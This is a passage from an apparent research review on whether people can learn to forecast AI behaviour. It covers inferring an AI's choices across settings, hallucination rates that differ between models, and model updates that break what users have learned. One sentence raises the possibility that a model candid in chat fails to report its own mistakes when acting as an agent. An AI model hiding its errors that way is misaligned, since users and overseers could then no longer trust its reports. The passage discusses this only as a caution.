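Treatment B works for three kinds of patient and treatment A for two, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose all the patients also take a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two kinds who already had it, and B works for one more of those kinds than A does. But nobody has seen how either treatment works on the other three kinds once their blood pressure is healthy. If the AI believes A would work for all three and B for none, it will prefer A by two. If it believes the reverse, it will prefer B by four. The original results fit both beliefs, so the observer can't predict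 which treatment the AI will choose.

In a simple case like this, an observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A only if:

B's lead among cases that already match the new setting > share of cases that do not match it

B's lead is 0.2 of all cases, which is less than the 0.6 that don't match, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90 percent of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, the same lead would have been enough to rule out A, because only 0.1 of the cases would have been unknown.

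An observer can often narrow down what an AI might decide by watching it in several settings. But an observer who knows only that part of the setting will change, not how, can't rule out any decision. The range of possible decisions also widens if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one the observer has in mind, for example if the AI is pursuing its own measure of a patient's health.

These limits apply to an observer who assumes as little as possible. Bellot and colleagues show that knowledge about causes can narrow the range, and users often have some of this knowledge. For example, a doctor may know how blood pressure affects each treatment. The theory also assumes that the AI has consistent beliefs and goals, which may describe some chatbots poorly.

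People who teach with examples can still use this result. More bookings on the same route would not help the traveler, but one booking on a route where the cheapest flight is slow would show whether the agent puts price first.

### Lessons that are true of only one model

Current models differ so much that a correct lesson about one can be badly wrong about another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions that a model did not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate.

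In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain some of the differences.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 59 percent wrongly, or about 24 questions, and the second answers 4 percent wrongly, or about 2. They decline to answer the rest. The first model's answers are therefore right about 71 percent of the time (60 of 84), and the second's about 97 percent (60 of 62). Someone who has learned from the second model that an answer is nearly always correct would accept too many answers from the first.

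A model that answers many factual questions correctly can still guess at others. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only one model answered more of the factual questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. A user impressed by its correct answers might wrongly conclude that it can also identify the questions it can't answer.

The same problem arises in tasks that have no correct answer. In He and colleagues' study, people predicted that the AI would give away about 32 of 100 tokens. The table shows how far off that prediction would be for three other models, and how far off people would be if they had learned that GPT-4o gives 49 and assumed that every model does the same.

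| Model | Tokens given | Miss with the original forecast | Miss after learning about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89 | 57 | 40 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0 | 32 | 49 |

The lesson would improve the forecast for one model and worsen it for the other two. People generalize from one AI to others, at least in their attitudes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor results from one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another experiment, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI do harm distrusted all AI systems more. They generalized less when a person had done the harm.

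A single model may also behave differently from one context to another. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A user who reads that a model is candid, and finds it candid in conversation, therefore can't be sure that it will report its own mistakes when it works as an agent.

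### Updates that break what users have learned

Developers regularly replace the model behind a product, so users can face a different model without switching products. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The AI is 95 percent accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts its advice on the patients for whom it is least reliable.

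The researchers tested this with the assembly-line game, in which players learn when to accept the judgment of an AI called Marvin. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

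Players earned more after an update that only removed errors. After an update that introduced new errors, they earned less while they learned the new pattern, and they did worse than they would have with the less accurate original. This last comparison is less certain because, as Bansal explains in his dissertation, no group played all 150 rounds without an update, so the researchers extrapolated from earlier games. Players could also relearn quickly because they saw the result of every round, while a doctor who finds out weeks later whether a patient has returned would need much longer.

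Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If the new version gets all of the original 80 right, the score is 1. If it gets only 68 of those 80 right, plus 17 of the other 20, it is still right on 85 cases, but the score is 68/80, or 0.85. Users would then face 12 new errors in cases where they had good reason to trust the AI.

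Compatibility scores can be much lower in practice. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved all the models, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong on 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right.

Developers can reduce new errors by changing what they train the model to minimize:

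total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the training penalize new errors more heavily. In simulations, a moderate value made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but pushing compatibility further lowered performance more. The method suits models that sort cases into categories. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a developer can't easily list everything its users have learned to expect.

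OpenAI's releases in fall 2026 show that what users learn about a chatbot can become outdated within months. In September, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent tests had found significantly fewer hallucinations in that model. In November, the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reviewed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The review reported that developers complained of more hallucinations, among other problems, even though the new model did better on general tests. A user who had learned in September to check fewer answers would have had reason to check more of them by late November. Artificial Analysis changed its set of factual questions in October, so its scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

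The update also seems to have changed how well the model understands instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". These impressions don't measure users' forecasts, but they concern the kind of wrong prediction that leaves a traveler with a nonrefundable ticket.

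No published experiment appears to have taught people how one language model behaves and then tested their forecasts of its successor. Researchers could run one by teaching all participants about the old version and then asking them to predict the new version's behavior. A third of the participants would hear nothing about the change, a third would learn only that the model was new, and a third would read a short note on which behaviors had changed. The new version should behave differently in some test cases and the same in others. Otherwise, people who discarded everything they had learned might appear to have understood the update.

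### Where each intervention stands

The table shows which forms of transfer researchers have tested for each intervention. "Failed" means that forecasts or decisions did not improve, or that people applied a lesson to cases where it was wrong.

| Intervention | New cases of the same task | Another task or decision | Another model or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and general warnings | Untested for forecasts | Untested | Untested |
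| Stated accuracy | Tested: changed how often people followed the AI | Untested | Untested |
| Behavior descriptions | Tested only with the description on screen: helped with two woodpecker species | Untested | Untested |
| Example outputs | Tested without a control group: people predicted familiar, simple rules well and others poorly | Untested | Untested |
| Onboarding | Tested: helped with traffic lights, failed with multiple-choice questions | Untested | Untested |
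| A model's explanations of its answers | Tested: no clear gain for people | Untested | Tested only with language models as readers: helped |
| Feedback on whether the AI was right | Tested: helped people recognize a reliable adviser and learn simple error patterns | Failed: people carried beliefs over to tasks where accuracy differed | Tested in a game: failed at first when an update added errors, helped when it only removed them |
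| Feedback on what the AI chose | Untested against a group without feedback | Untested | Untested |
| Debiasing training | Tested on human judgment: benefits lasted two to three months | Tested on human judgment: some transfer to a business case | Untested |
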